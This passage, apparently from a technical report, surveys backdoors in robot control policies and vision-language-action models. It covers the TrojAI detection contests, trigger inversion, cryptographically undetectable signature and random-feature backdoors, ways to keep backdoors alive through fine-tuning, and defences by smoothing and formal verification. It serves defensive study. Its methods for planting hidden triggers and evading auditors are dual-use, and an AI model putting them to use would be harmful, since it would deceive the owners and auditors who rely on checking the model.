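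Other defences leave the weights unchanged and try to hide the trigger from the model while the robot runs. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small patch of the image that, when covered, lets the model's internal signals return to normal. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) masks regions that attract abnormal attention and reconstructs the image without them. Neither would help against a trigger that isn't in the image, such as a word or the arm's starting pose.

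An owner who suspects that a base model is compromised but doesn't know the trigger can still fine-tune a model from another publisher. This requires a second round of fine-tuning and trust in the other publisher.

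## The TrojAI contests: searching trained agents for backdoors

Switching to another publisher's model is expensive, so an owner would first want to know whether their current model has a backdoor. TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on which Reese and colleagues reported, began in 2020 and tried to detect backdoors by examining finished models. Its evaluators trained 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. The networks' tasks included classifying traffic signs, spotting malware and steering a simulated vehicle.

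In each round, the evaluators published some of the models, along with which ones had backdoors, and kept the rest hidden on computers at NIST. Research teams studied the published models and submitted a detector, a program that estimates the probability that a model has a backdoor. The detector ran on the hidden models without an internet connection or human help. It received each model but not its training data.

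### Scoring a detector

The programme's main measure in later rounds was ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector's user rejects any model whose estimated probability of being backdoored is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoored models but also rejects more clean ones. The curve plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models wrongly rejected at every threshold.

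The area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) is the chance that the detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Early rounds used cross-entropy instead, which penalizes confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 0.999 probability of having a backdoor adds 6.9 to the loss, while giving it 0.9 adds 2.3. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers. In one round, the detector with the best cross-entropy output only 0 or 0.92, and its ROC-AUC was 0.958. Another detector from the same team separated the models better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992, but had a worse cross-entropy.

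### Two ways to search a finished network

Weight analysis uses only the numbers stored in the network. For every layer of the published models, a team computes summary figures such as the minimum, maximum and average weight, the spread, and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer amplifies different combinations of its inputs. The team then trains an ordinary classifier on these figures, using the published answers as labels. To assess a new model, the detector computes the same figures and runs the classifier on them. This is fast because the detector never runs the network itself. One such detector took about ten minutes to evaluate the first agent round and had a ROC-AUC of 0.99.

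Comparing individual weights across models is harder because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their connections moves their weights in the file without changing what the network does. Sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them avoids this problem. On one set of handwritten-digit classifiers, sorting raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

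Sorting made detection worse on some models that evaluators had fine-tuned from a shared original, probably because their neurons were still in the same order. Subtracting the original's weights generally helps with such models, since it leaves only what fine-tuning changed. An owner could do the same with a fine-tuned VLA and its published base model, but would miss a backdoor already in the base.

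Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour. Neural Cleanse, a well-known version from 2019, looks for a small patch that makes an image classifier give the same label to every picture. The owner takes clean pictures *x*, picks a label *t* and writes the altered picture as

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m* *p*

where *p* holds the patch's colours and the mask *m* is 1 for pixels that the patch covers and 0 elsewhere. Starting from a random patch, the program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's answer. It then adjusts *m* and *p* step by step to reduce

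*L*(*f*(*x*′), *t*) + λ|*m*|

Here *L* is the error of the network *f* measured against the label *t*, |*m*| is the size of the patch, and λ sets how heavily size is weighted. The owner repeats the search for every label. Making the network classify any traffic sign as a speed-limit sign should normally take a large patch, so if one label needs a far smaller patch than the rest, the network may well have a backdoor for that label.

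Unlike weight statistics, trigger inversion gives the owner a candidate trigger to test. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. But it can be very slow. In one object-detection round with a limit of ten minutes per model, several existing tools needed 50 hours on average, and a team had to design a new one that finished in a few hundred seconds. The search also works best for small, consistent triggers. One of TrojAI's teams showed that an attacker can hide a trigger from this kind of search without making the trigger less effective.

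### Commands instead of labels

Neural Cleanse tries each label in a short list, but a controller with continuous commands has no such list. Dividing each command into 20 levels would create one, but an arm with seven motors would then have 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, combinations to try. Comparing patch sizes would not work well either, since almost any patch shifts a wheel speed a little.

*TMT* points out that the action a triggered VLA takes can differ from one moment to the next. For example, a vehicle that has learned to ram obstacles turns left or right depending on where the obstacle is, so no single command identifies the backdoor.

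Researchers have therefore searched for inputs that make an agent fail at its task. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) studied agents with backdoors triggered by a sequence of moves by an opponent. Once triggered, a backdoored agent did worse than a clean one even if the opponent then stood still or moved at random. The difference was hard to see at the first step but showed up in the total reward after about 40 steps.

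*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches for the opponent's moves that leave the agent with the lowest return. After finding a trigger, the method changes the agent's choices during use to avoid it.

An owner needs a simulator and a reward formula for this kind of search. A low return doesn't prove there is a backdoor, since a skilful opponent can also beat an agent without one. The search could also miss a backdoor that barely lowers the agent's reward, such as one that makes a delivery robot take a short detour past somebody's window.

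### Four rounds with trained agents

The evaluators' early experiments used artificial triggers. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes an agent that plays the Atari game Boxing by reading numbers from the game's memory. The trigger added 100 to each number, wrapping round at 256, and the agent's rewards changed sign whenever the trigger was present.

In LavaWorld, the first agent round, the agent crosses a grid to reach a green goal and dies if it steps into lava. It sees only the 7 by 7 block of squares in front of it, encoded as small whole numbers. The trigger multiplied these numbers by one constant and added another, which made a backdoored agent walk into the lava. To use this trigger on a robot, an attacker would have to alter the signal between the sensor and the network, which is unlikely to be possible.

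Later rounds used triggers that can occur naturally in the agent's surroundings. Ashcraft and Karra (2021) call these in-distribution triggers in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*. In Randomized LavaWorld, lava appears in random squares, and the trigger is five lava squares in the shape of a cross. In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object in a room, then goes down a corridor with randomly coloured walls and has to turn towards the matching object at the end. A particular pattern of wall colours makes it turn towards the wrong object. When it reaches the turn, it can no longer see the first object or the pattern, so its network needs a memory.

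The last round, Safety Gymnasium, came closest to a real robot. A simulated vehicle with separately driven left and right wheels has to reach a green target and avoid a red obstacle. Its 360-degree laser sensor reports the direction and distance of the target, the obstacle and some teal cubes, with a separate channel for each type of object. The cubes normally wander at random and don't obstruct the vehicle.

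In poisoned training, the cubes sometimes held consistent positions around the vehicle, such as flanking or tailing it. When they did, the evaluators reversed the reward, so the vehicle learned to chase the obstacle instead of the target. An attacker could trigger this behavior without touching the vehicle or its software. A few people or other robots moving in formation might be enough, and a tester who drove the vehicle through ordinary traffic might never see that formation.

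| Round | Hidden test models | Qualifying detectors | Mean ROC-AUC | Best team's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | 296 | 19, from 5 teams | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Colorful Memory | 48 | 17, from 5 teams | 0.947 | 0.981 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 80 | 8, from 4 teams | 0.950 | 0.999 |

If half of the 80 vehicle models had backdoors, they form 1,600 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. A detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.950 would then have rated the clean model as more likely to have a backdoor in about 80 of those pairs. Reese and colleagues' breakdown of the results implies that the eight detectors classified the vehicle models correctly 89.5% of the time. The figure for Colorful Memory was 87.0%, and 12 of the 17 detectors misclassified one model that had its own pattern of wall colours.

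Detectors were correct about 95% of the time for some positions of one of the cubes and 82% for others. They also did worse on deeper and narrower networks, and on vehicles with a higher success rate. The last result is unwelcome because buyers will prefer the vehicles that succeed most often.

### What the averages leave out

The means in the table cover only detectors that had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5 and could process more than half of the models. No mean could therefore be below 0.85. The evaluators selected these detectors to learn which models are hard to classify. Five of the eight Safety Gymnasium detectors also came from one team.

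This makes the contrast with language models less clear than it looks. In an October 2024 round, detectors for language models scored below 0.6, little better than guessing, but that figure included entries without requiring a minimum score. In another language-model round six months earlier, two teams scored a perfect 1.00 on 12 models. Those models were easier to detect because they had memorised their trigger phrases and would complete a phrase when given its first word.

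Teams could have tuned their detectors to the hidden models by submitting repeatedly. The evaluators checked for this in an image round and found that scores were about as good on another set of models held in reserve.

A bigger concern is that teams had labelled sample models, 80 for the vehicle round and 222 for Randomized LavaWorld, all made in the same way as the hidden models. A buyer would have to train such a collection and guess what kind of backdoor to include. That might be affordable for the vehicle, whose model files average about 1 MB, but it would be far more expensive for OpenVLA, which has about seven billion parameters.

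### How many alarms would be true

Suppose a company screens 100,000 models from a public repository, and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. Its detector catches 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It then flags 95 of the 100 backdoored models and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so the share of alarms that are true is

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

The screening still helps, because only 5 of the 94,910 models that pass have a backdoor, or about one in 19,000. But a company that rejected every flagged model would reject about 53 good models for each backdoored one. The share of alarms that are true also depends heavily on how common backdoors are. If one in ten of a supplier's models is backdoored, 68% of the alarms are true.

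For half of the repository alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. A contest with 40 clean models cannot establish a rate that low, because a detector with a false-alarm rate of 7% still has about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on them. To be similarly confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the evaluators would need about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

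### Clean models that look backdoored

A second detector would reduce false alarms only if it made different mistakes from the first. But in most of the early rounds the evaluators checked, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams.

Some of these models may have natural backdoors, which are weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a network that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this. The evaluators looked for such weaknesses in traffic-sign classifiers by searching for patches that changed the network's answer. After they excluded the patches that matched a planted trigger, the rest worked about as well on clean networks as on backdoored ones. Trigger inversion can therefore find a working trigger in a network that nobody has tampered with.

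In some rounds, the clean models commonly flagged as backdoored had also received more adversarial training, which engineers use to make a network resist small changes to its input. The evaluators haven't shown that this training caused the false alarms.

An alarm of this kind still warns a robot's owner of a real weakness, but it isn't evidence that the supplier is dishonest.

### Weak transfer and incomplete removal

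The evaluators tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. Most did well only on the round they were built for, though one group's detectors became more general over time. Adapting a method from images to text took the teams a lot of extra work and often failed.

One agent detector was an exception. It measures how much each part of an ordinary observation raises or lowers the agent's preference for an action and its estimate of future reward. Lava ahead lowered a clean LavaWorld agent's preference for moving forward but did not lower the backdoored agent's, even though no trigger was present. The detector's ROC-AUC was 0.99 on LavaWorld and 0.98 on Randomized LavaWorld, without any adjustment for the second game.

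However, the two games are very similar, and in both the backdoor teaches the agent to seek lava. A backdoor that makes a robot stop near its charging station might not leave a comparable trace. The detector also uses the agent's reward estimates, which a finished robot doesn't need, so a supplier could leave them out of the file.

TrojAI also held two contests in removing backdoors, one for image classifiers and one for language models. The score was

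(share of the attack's success removed) × (share of ordinary performance kept)

On image classifiers, one method scored at least 0.94 by correcting the network's internal signals while it ran. It had learned these corrections from a collection of clean and backdoored models. The best entry for language models scored only 0.52, and the backdoors still worked in about 66% of triggered trials. Another entry reduced this to about 41%, but its models got only 25% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, about the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. Neither contest included agents.

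### Detectors built for robot policies

TrojAI had no round for VLAs, and most newer detectors for robot policies monitor the robot while it runs instead of examining the model beforehand. *TMT* describes one such monitor, which its developers tested on three kinds of VLA backdoor, using tasks that were new to the detector. On a real robot, it detected every triggered case and raised no false alarms. Such tests are usually small because robot trials are slow. Zero false alarms in 50 clean runs, for example, would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%.

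*PolicyGuard* (2026) needs no access to the agent's weights. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, to the agent's normal behaviour. When the agent departs from that behaviour, the uncertainty rises and the detector flags the step. According to the paper, the method also detects hard-coded attacks that defeat earlier defences.

Yu and colleagues report that a backdoor shifts the distribution of a policy's actions, especially the rare extreme ones, even when no trigger is present. An owner with reliable records of clean behaviour for comparison might therefore notice a backdoor before anyone uses it.

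Speed matters for all of these monitors. If a monitor had to add up rewards over 40 steps, as in *PolicyCleanse*, a robot that receives five commands a second would drive for eight seconds before the monitor could raise an alarm. Checking each step separately avoids this delay, but one odd command is weaker evidence than a long run of them.

Fu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both defend against attacks by masking suspicious parts of the camera image. Both groups report that attacks succeed less often, with little loss of ordinary performance. Masking would be risky against a trigger like the one in Safety Gymnasium, because it could hide nearby objects that the vehicle needs to avoid.

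Attackers can also adapt to a detector. Syeda and Elmahallawy found that a standard anomaly detector caught 96% to 98% of simpler VLA backdoors but only 1% to 18% of more elaborate ones. A detection rate measured on known attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector will catch new ones. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test.

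## The proof that some backdoors cannot be detected

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can evade every possible detector, provided that certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on its own records and finds it accurate. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to change a few digits of any application so that the model approves the loan. The company could sell this service to applicants.

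### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of programs. The first trains a model *h̃* and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input *x* into a nearby input *x*′ for which the model gives the opposite answer. The trigger is a small change that the attacker calculates, and it may differ for every input.

Now give an auditor either an honest model *h* or the backdoored *h̃*. The auditor runs some test *A*, which outputs 1 if the model seems backdoored. The test's advantage is

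|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1]|

and a test that only guesses has an advantage of 0. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that sets the length of the secret. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of *n*. The definition covers tests that nobody has invented yet, but not tests with unlimited computing time.

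A black-box test may only feed the model inputs and read its outputs. A white-box test also gets the weights and the training data.

### A digital signature as the trigger

A digital signature scheme has two keys. The holder of the private key can compute a signature, a string of bits that is valid for one particular message. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to produce one.

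The attacker takes a finished model *h* and adds a checker that contains the public key. The checker reads every input as a message *w*, an answer *y* and a possible signature σ:

*h̃*(*w*, *y*, σ) = the answer that *y* stands for, if σ is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*)

*h̃*(*w*, *y*, σ) = *h*(*w*, *y*, σ) otherwise

The construction works for any model. The backdoored version can differ from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. An auditor who found such an input would have forged a signature, and the theorem assumes that no efficient program can do that. The two models therefore agree on every input the auditor can find, so no efficient black-box test can distinguish them.

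A backdoor triggered by a secret password would also defeat black-box tests, but anyone who read the weights could find the password and use it. The signature version stores only the public key in its weights, so even an auditor who has all the weights cannot construct an input that activates the backdoor. This rules out trigger inversion. Seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one either.

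The auditor might still notice the checker, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide. In *Backdoors in ML Models*, their notes on a lecture by one of the paper's co-authors, Choi and Wu (2026) point out that an auditor with the weights could inspect the checker directly. The structural inspection that would reveal the wheeled robot's hidden network should also reveal the checker.

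Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the checker, because clean examples contain no valid signatures. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved that an attacker can rebuild any network so that ordinary gradient-based training doesn't change it. The rebuilt network holds three copies of the original and takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one vote, which isn't enough to change the output, so the gradient is zero for every weight. An owner would probably notice this, since the network is about three times as large and learns nothing from fine-tuning.

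### Tampering only with the random numbers

The paper's other main result is about backdoors that survive a white-box test. It applies to random-feature models, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the final weights *w*ᵢ. The model's answer is the sign of

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

where the vectors *g*ᵢ and offsets *b*ᵢ are random. The attacker picks a secret vector *k* and draws each *g*ᵢ so that *g*ᵢ · *k* is very close to a whole number plus one half. The rest of the training is honest.

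To use the backdoor, the attacker adds *k* to the input. Each angle then grows by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, which reverses the sign of its cosine. The sum changes sign, and so does the answer, unless the sum was very close to zero.

The tampered vectors lie in thin parallel layers, a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows *k* can easily detect the layers, but without *k* the vectors look like ordinary random ones. Telling the two apart efficiently would solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Earlier work proved that this would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no such algorithm exists. The training program is the same in both cases, so a test that could distinguish the finished models could also distinguish the two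 kinds of random vectors.

Proof that the company ran the right program on the right data would not rule out the backdoor. The customer could prevent it by supplying the random numbers and verifying that the company used them. The trigger is also easy to steal because it is the same vector for every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the trigger by subtracting one from the other.

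*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) built this backdoor with ordinary numerical software, which shows that an attacker needs no special cryptographic tools. Its statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored and clean models, but these results add little to the proof, which covers all efficient tests.

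The backdoor also gives its owner less power than it seems to. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work even better. Apparently, these models are so easy to fool that having the key helps little.

### How far the proofs reach

Both theorems concern models that return one label or one number for each input, and neither covers a robot whose commands affect what it senses next. The signature backdoor should carry over to controllers easily, because its signature checker can change a wheel speed just as it changes a label. The random-feature backdoor is much more specialised. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for another kind of network with one random hidden layer, but engineers normally train every layer of a robot controller.

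The theorems also don't show that anyone has used such backdoors, or that the ones researchers find in practice are of this kind. TrojAI's detectors caught most of the backdoors in its trained agents. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect backdoors made by data poisoning to leave detectable traces. They think some of the backdoors Hong and colleagues made by editing weights might meet their definition of undetectable, but nobody has proved it.

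Later work covers more kinds of network. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor works in deep networks whose first layer is fixed and random and compresses *n* input values into *m* numbers. The later layers must neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs. Someone with the secret can find two distant inputs that produce nearly the same output, and no efficient attacker can find such a pair without it. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(*m*/*n*) in detecting the backdoor, ignoring logarithmic factors. That isn't always tiny, since it is about 0.1 for a layer that compresses 10,000 input values into 100 numbers.

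Bogdanov and colleagues also describe attempts to extend these backdoors to more practical models. A 2024 construction covers some language models, but it is far too slow to use, and even its models without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) targets modern image classifiers and reports that its backdoor withstood several defences. This evidence is experimental, so a new defence could still defeat the backdoor.

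### Cryptographic attacks in 2026

If the cryptographic assumptions were false, the proofs would fail, and auditors might be able to detect these backdoors. AI models helped find several new attacks on cryptography in 2026.

The signature backdoor needs only one secure signature scheme. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack roughly halves HAWK's security in bits but still takes exponential time, and that it doesn't transfer to the related Falcon scheme. An attacker could use a different scheme, so overturning the theorem would require showing that no secure scheme exists.

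On 30 November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems, a result more relevant to the random-feature backdoor. The algorithm would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the theorem counts any algorithm as efficient if the resources it needs grow slowly enough, however impractical it is, so the size of the machine doesn't settle whether the algorithm affects the theorem.

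Anthropic's algorithm applies to structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularities that make encryption faster. Some slightly faster attacks for ordinary computers also apply to structured lattices, and IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* traces them to OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, however, assume only that the problems are hard for arbitrary lattices. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's three other papers increased the company's confidence in lattices without the extra structure, so the theorem's assumption looks slightly safer than before.

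A draft from August claimed to give a quantum algorithm that could have threatened unstructured lattices as well. According to the notes for the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, the claim appears to have failed. Even a working quantum attack might not help an auditor who has only ordinary computers. Collins and colleagues cite a later proof that bases the hardness of continuous learning with errors on what ordinary computers can do.

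### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner might be able to remove a backdoor that no test can find, just as people wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. This comparison appears in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which credits it to Or Zamir.

The 2022 paper had already proposed one method, smoothing. The owner adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the outputs. If σ is the size of the noise, the averages for *x* and *x*′ differ by at most

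*e*√2 · ‖*x* − *x*′‖ / σ

whatever the network contains. On an output scale from −1 to 1, an attacker who changes the input by a distance of 1 can shift the average by no more than about 0.1 when σ is 40. But noise also blurs legitimate differences, and a robot may need to react sharply to a few centimetres near an obstacle. An attacker who knows σ can also use a larger change.

Smoothing also fails if the attacker has corrupted all the inputs around a point. For example, the wheeled robot's trigger is a 20 cm square. Near its centre, noise of two or three centimetres leaves almost every noisy copy of the input inside the square, so the average command is still the attacker's.

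Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the model far from the input in question. They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the owner picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with 101 random values of *u* and taking the majority answer gives the correct sum about 99% of the time, even if the program is always wrong about *x* + *y* itself.

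This works because addition's simple structure links the answer at one point to the answers at others. The paper's proofs cover models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the right movements for a robot arm depend on camera pixels in any of these ways. In a 2024 analysis that treats the problem as a game between attacker and defender, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues also found that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

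Choi and Wu describe a simpler remedy for the signature backdoor, which is to write zeros or random bits over the part of the input that would hold the signature. The owner must know which part that is and be able to do without the data in it.

### Counting the bits a robot receives

The signature theorem requires an input longer than the signature. The wheeled robot's controller receives four coordinates and a heading. If the floor measures 4 by 4 metres and the sensors are accurate to 1 cm and 1 degree, the number of possible inputs is

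400⁴ × 360 ≈ 9.2 × 10¹² ≈ 2⁴³

so each step delivers about 43 bits. A signature in the widely used Ed25519 scheme takes 512 bits, and one in the newer ML-DSA standard takes more than 19,000. A shorter secret wouldn't be safe from a tester, who could try all 9.2 trillion inputs.

That test is practical. A network with 100,000 parameters needs about 200,000 operations per input, or 1.8 × 10¹⁸ in total. A graphics processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about five hours. Unlike the evenly spaced search described earlier, this test tries every reading the sensors can report at that resolution, so it misses no trigger, however narrow. But if the tester compares the commands with the classical controller's, the test would still miss a backdoor that changes them by less than the copy's normal error.

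The count of 43 bits assumes that the network receives rounded numbers. Software often passes each measurement as a 32-bit number, which makes 160 bits for five inputs. The extra digits have no physical meaning, but someone who controls the positioning software or sends the robot its targets could hide a secret code in them. Testing at 1 mm and 0.1 degrees would take 100,000 times as long, or about 58 years on the same processor. Rounding every input to 1 cm and 1 degree before it reaches the network is much easier. The owner must do this in separate code that the supplier doesn't control, and check that the robot still drives well.

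A controller with memory could also collect a signature over several steps. The robot's position can't jump freely between steps, but its target can, and the target's two coordinates carry about 17 bits. Thirty targets, sent over six seconds at five steps per second, would be enough for 512 bits. The controller that Younesi and colleagues attacked has no memory, which an owner can check from the network's structure.

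Exhaustive testing is infeasible for a policy that uses a camera. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 1.2 million bits, which is more than enough to hold a signature. An attacker who can alter the image file between the camera and the network could insert a signature exactly. A printed pattern is less reliable because the lens, the lighting and the sensor's noise can change how it is read, and a single wrong bit makes a signature invalid. If the network reads each of 512 bits correctly 99% of the time, it reads them all correctly in only 0.6% of images.

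Error-correcting codes could fix many such mistakes, as they do in QR codes. But the network would then need extra components to find and decode the pattern, which would give an inspector more to notice. The attacker also can't predict the rest of the image, so the printed signature would have to be for a fixed message, and anyone who photographed the pattern could reuse it.

A vision-language-action model also accepts written instructions, which reach it without noise. About 86 characters from a 64-character alphabet can hold 512 bits. An owner can close this channel by restricting instructions to a fixed list.

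## Formal verification of a tampered controller

Formal verification covers every input in a stated set by working on whole ranges of inputs at once. Testing each input separately is practical only for a controller with a few coarse inputs. The owner specifies a property, such as "the robot never drives faster than 1.5 metres per second", and the set of inputs for which it must hold. A program called a verifier then returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the property) or "unknown", usually because it ran out of time.

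### Passing ranges through a network

A typical network alternates between adding up weighted inputs and applying a simple function to each sum. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A verifier can apply both steps to ranges as well as single numbers. For instance, if a sum lies between −1 and 3, its ReLU lies between 0 and 3.

Here is an invented controller with one input *x* between −1 and 1, two neurons *a* and *b*, and a wheel speed *y*:

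*a* = ReLU(2*x* + 1)

*b* = ReLU(2*x* − 1)

*y* = *a* − *b*

Suppose the property is that the speed *y* never exceeds 2.5. The sum 2*x* + 1 ranges from −1 to 3, so *a* is between 0 and 3. Similarly, *b* is between 0 and 1. The speed is therefore at most 3 − 0 = 3, which is too high to prove the property. This bound is an overestimate, because *a* reaches 3 only when *x* = 1, and *b* is then 1 rather than 0. The verifier therefore splits the input range into pieces and tries again on each.

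| Range of *x* | Range of *a* | Range of *b* | Range of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 2.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

No piece allows more than 2.5, so the property holds for every *x* from −1 to 1, including all the values nobody tried.

A verifier can also split the problem into cases by the sign of a neuron's input. If 2*x* − 1 is negative, then *b* is 0 and *x* is below 0.5, so *y* is below 2. Otherwise *y* = (2*x* + 1) − (2*x* − 1), which is exactly 2. Two cases are enough here because the verifier kept the formulas instead of only their ranges. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every neuron. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best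 tools have converged on one design, which carries simple linear formulas through the network on a graphics processor and splits only where the bounds are too loose.

Suppose someone adds neurons that raise *y* to 5 when *x* is between 0.300 and 0.301. A random test has a one in 2,000 chance of hitting that interval. The verifier has no information about the trigger either, but any correct upper bound for a piece that contains the interval must be at least 5. The verifier can prove the property for the other pieces but has to keep splitting this one. Eventually it evaluates the network at a point inside the interval, gets 5 and returns that point as a counterexample.

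### A speed limit for the wheeled robot

The same reasoning applies to the robot whose hidden network multiplies both wheel speeds by *m*. The classical controller that Younesi and colleagues copied sets the forward speed to 20 cm per second for each metre the target is ahead. On a 4-by-4-metre floor, no target is more than 5.7 metres away, so this controller never exceeds about 1.1 metres per second. A limit of 1.5 metres per second leaves room for the copy's errors.

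The speeding attack makes this property false. If the robot is at the charging station and its next target is the opposite corner of the floor, almost five metres away, the normal controller commands a speed of 1 metre per second and the tampered one commands about 10. A verifier that covers every position, heading and target cannot prove that the limit holds for any piece that includes such a state. Its counterexample would also show the owner roughly where the trigger is.

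The drive that Younesi and colleagues simulated would not break this limit. The robot was heading for the station and was at most 14 cm away once it was inside the trigger square. Its normal speed at that distance is below 3 cm per second, so a tenfold increase brings it to at most 28 cm per second. The verifier succeeds because Younesi and colleagues trained the hidden network to respond only to the robot's position, so it also speeds up a robot that is leaving the station. An attacker who restricted the trigger to robots heading for the station would pass the check.

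To catch this narrower attack, the owner needs a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks, such as 0.3 times the distance per second plus 5 cm per second. At 14 cm the limit is about 9 cm per second, which the tampered controller exceeds while the untampered controller stays within it. The older competition format for properties could not directly relate outputs to inputs, so researchers who needed such a limit had to add connections that copied the inputs to the network's output.

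The verifier also has to handle the product of two network outputs. If *m* lies between 1 and 10 and the normal speed between 0 and 1.1, their product lies between 0 and 11, so the initial bound for the whole floor is too loose to be useful. Splitting the floor separates the area around the station from the rest, where *m* stays near 1 and the limit is easy to prove.

Some verifiers cannot process the product of two unknowns. In a ReLU network, everything is linear once the verifier has fixed which neurons are active, so standard methods for linear equations and inequalities can settle each case. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that multiplying two unknowns, in this case a signal and a weight that a hardware fault may have changed, makes the constraints polynomial, so the usual encodings no longer work. The robot's main controller adds another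 complication because it uses SiLU, a smooth function, instead of ReLU.

Tools based on bounds are more flexible. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a power-grid task with quadratic and trigonometric functions, and a new format for properties that allows nonlinear operations and several networks. The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, accepts many functions besides ReLU. Nobody seems to have run it on the wheeled robot's controller, but it should be able to handle a network with five inputs and fewer than 800 neurons.

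### Proving that the robot arrives

In the stopping attack *m* is 0, so the robot stops, which satisfies any speed limit. To detect the attack, the owner needs to verify progress, for example that the robot gets within 5 cm of the charging station in 150 steps (30 seconds). At the published gain, a robot facing the station closes 4% of the remaining distance per step (the 30% in the earlier overshoot example was invented). From four metres away it needs 108 steps, which leaves 42 for turning. The tampered robot stops 9 cm from the station, so it fails this test. The speeding attack would probably pass, because a robot that closes 40% of the distance per step arrives sooner, so the owner needs to verify both speed and progress.

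Whether a robot reaches its goal depends on the whole loop of network, wheels and floor. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's commands for that set, and uses the equations of motion to calculate a new set that contains every possible next state. It repeats this for every step. The robot is certain to reach the goal if the final set lies entirely within it.

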